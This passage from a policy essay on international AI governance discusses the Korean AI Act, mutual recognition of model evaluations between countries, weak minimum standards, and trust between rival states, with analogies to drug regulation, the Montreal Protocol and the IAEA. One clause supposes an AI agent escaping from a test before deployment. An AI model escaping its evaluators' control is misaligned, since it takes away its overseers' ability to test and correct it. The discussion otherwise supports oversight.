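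In his later article on the Korean Act, Park adds that the law itself must state plainly who has to protect whom. No technical standard could have helped the rejected job applicant in his hiring example, because choosing whom to protect is a decision about rights.

Park's categories work well for uses of AI but less well for general-purpose models. He deliberately avoids a separate legal category for such models and divides the life of an AI system into learning and deployment. His rules for the learning phase mainly concern data, copyright and privacy, so a model's help with biological weapons would have to be covered as misuse of generative AI. The scheme has no obvious place for an agent that escapes from a test before anyone has deployed it. For the most capable models, Park relies on the national safety institutes, which would each evaluate models according to international standards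 and recognise one another's results.

### How mutual recognition of evaluations could work

A government can accept another country's test result without adopting the decision that country bases on it. Suppose the Korean institute finds that a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and that South Korea requires extra safeguards at 15 or more tasks while the EU requires them at 10 or more. The EU could accept the Korean result and require the safeguards, even though South Korea would not. The developer would pay for only one evaluation, and each government would still set its own threshold.

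Both sides would need to know which version of the model the institute tested and how much access it had. The World Internet Conference points out that the same model may produce different results under different tests, and recommends that evaluators separate a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A score of 12 with safeguards off means something very different from the same score with them on. Joel Christoph's common reporting format, which would record such details, is therefore necessary for recognition.

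Medicines regulators have shown that national authorities can carry out common standards, though setting this up is slow. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but never fully implemented the agreement. They tried again in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration assessed each member state's inspectorate separately and had accepted all of them by July 2019. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

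SB 53 already contains a small version of this idea. California's emergency office can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's if the federal rule is at least about as strict. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then also meets the state's requirement. Legislators could extend this to the EU's rule by amending the law, which mentions only federal requirements.

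If every country recognises evaluations from the same laboratory, they all lose the protection that varied test methods give, as the 737 MAX crashes illustrate. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring two independent evaluations for the most serious dangers and recognising both, which would still cost much less than a separate evaluation for every country.

### Weak minimums and distrustful partners

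Critics of common minimums expect them to fall to whatever the least willing government accepts. If four countries would accept strictness levels of 2, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and all four must agree, the minimum will be 2. Three of them could agree on 5 without the fourth, but that does little good if the fourth has the dangerous developer. The Paris Call has both problems, since its commitments are full of qualifications and the United States and China still didn't sign it.

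A low minimum can also do harm if governments treat it as the most that anyone may reasonably demand. Companies could argue, especially in trade disputes, that a country asking for more is departing from the international standard. Stating clearly that the standard is a minimum would only partly prevent this.

Governments can raise minimum standards over time, though. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, but three years later governments agreed to phase them out completely. Better evidence about the damage and cheaper substitutes made this easier, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join. AI lacks one of these advantages, because developers can't yet buy a substitute for their models' dangerous abilities. Restricting market access for developers that refuse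 evaluation would be the closest equivalent of the trade measures.

Mutual recognition between rivals is even harder. About thirty countries accept one another's security certifications for IT products under a system called Common Criteria. In 2014 they limited automatic recognition, for most products, to the less demanding levels of testing. China and Russia are not members. If friendly governments hesitate to rely on one another's deeper security tests, the United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese laboratory's assurance that a Chinese model can't attack American power stations.

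The Basel Committee is the best evidence that rival countries can work under common rules. China and the United States both belong to it, and in 2013 the other members rated China's capital rules compliant. But the reviewers looked mainly at published regulations, and a grading mistake would not have endangered any country's national security. An AI evaluator needs access to the model itself, preferably without its safeguards, and a detailed report could help readers misuse the model.

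The IAEA uses international inspectors, so a government doesn't have to let a rival's officials into its laboratories. AI has no such inspectorate. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence but does not test models. A neutral testing body would need computing power, expensive staff and access to unreleased models from companies whose governments treat them as strategic assets. It could start with public models, which are easier to access, but it would then find the most dangerous abilities only after the models had been released.
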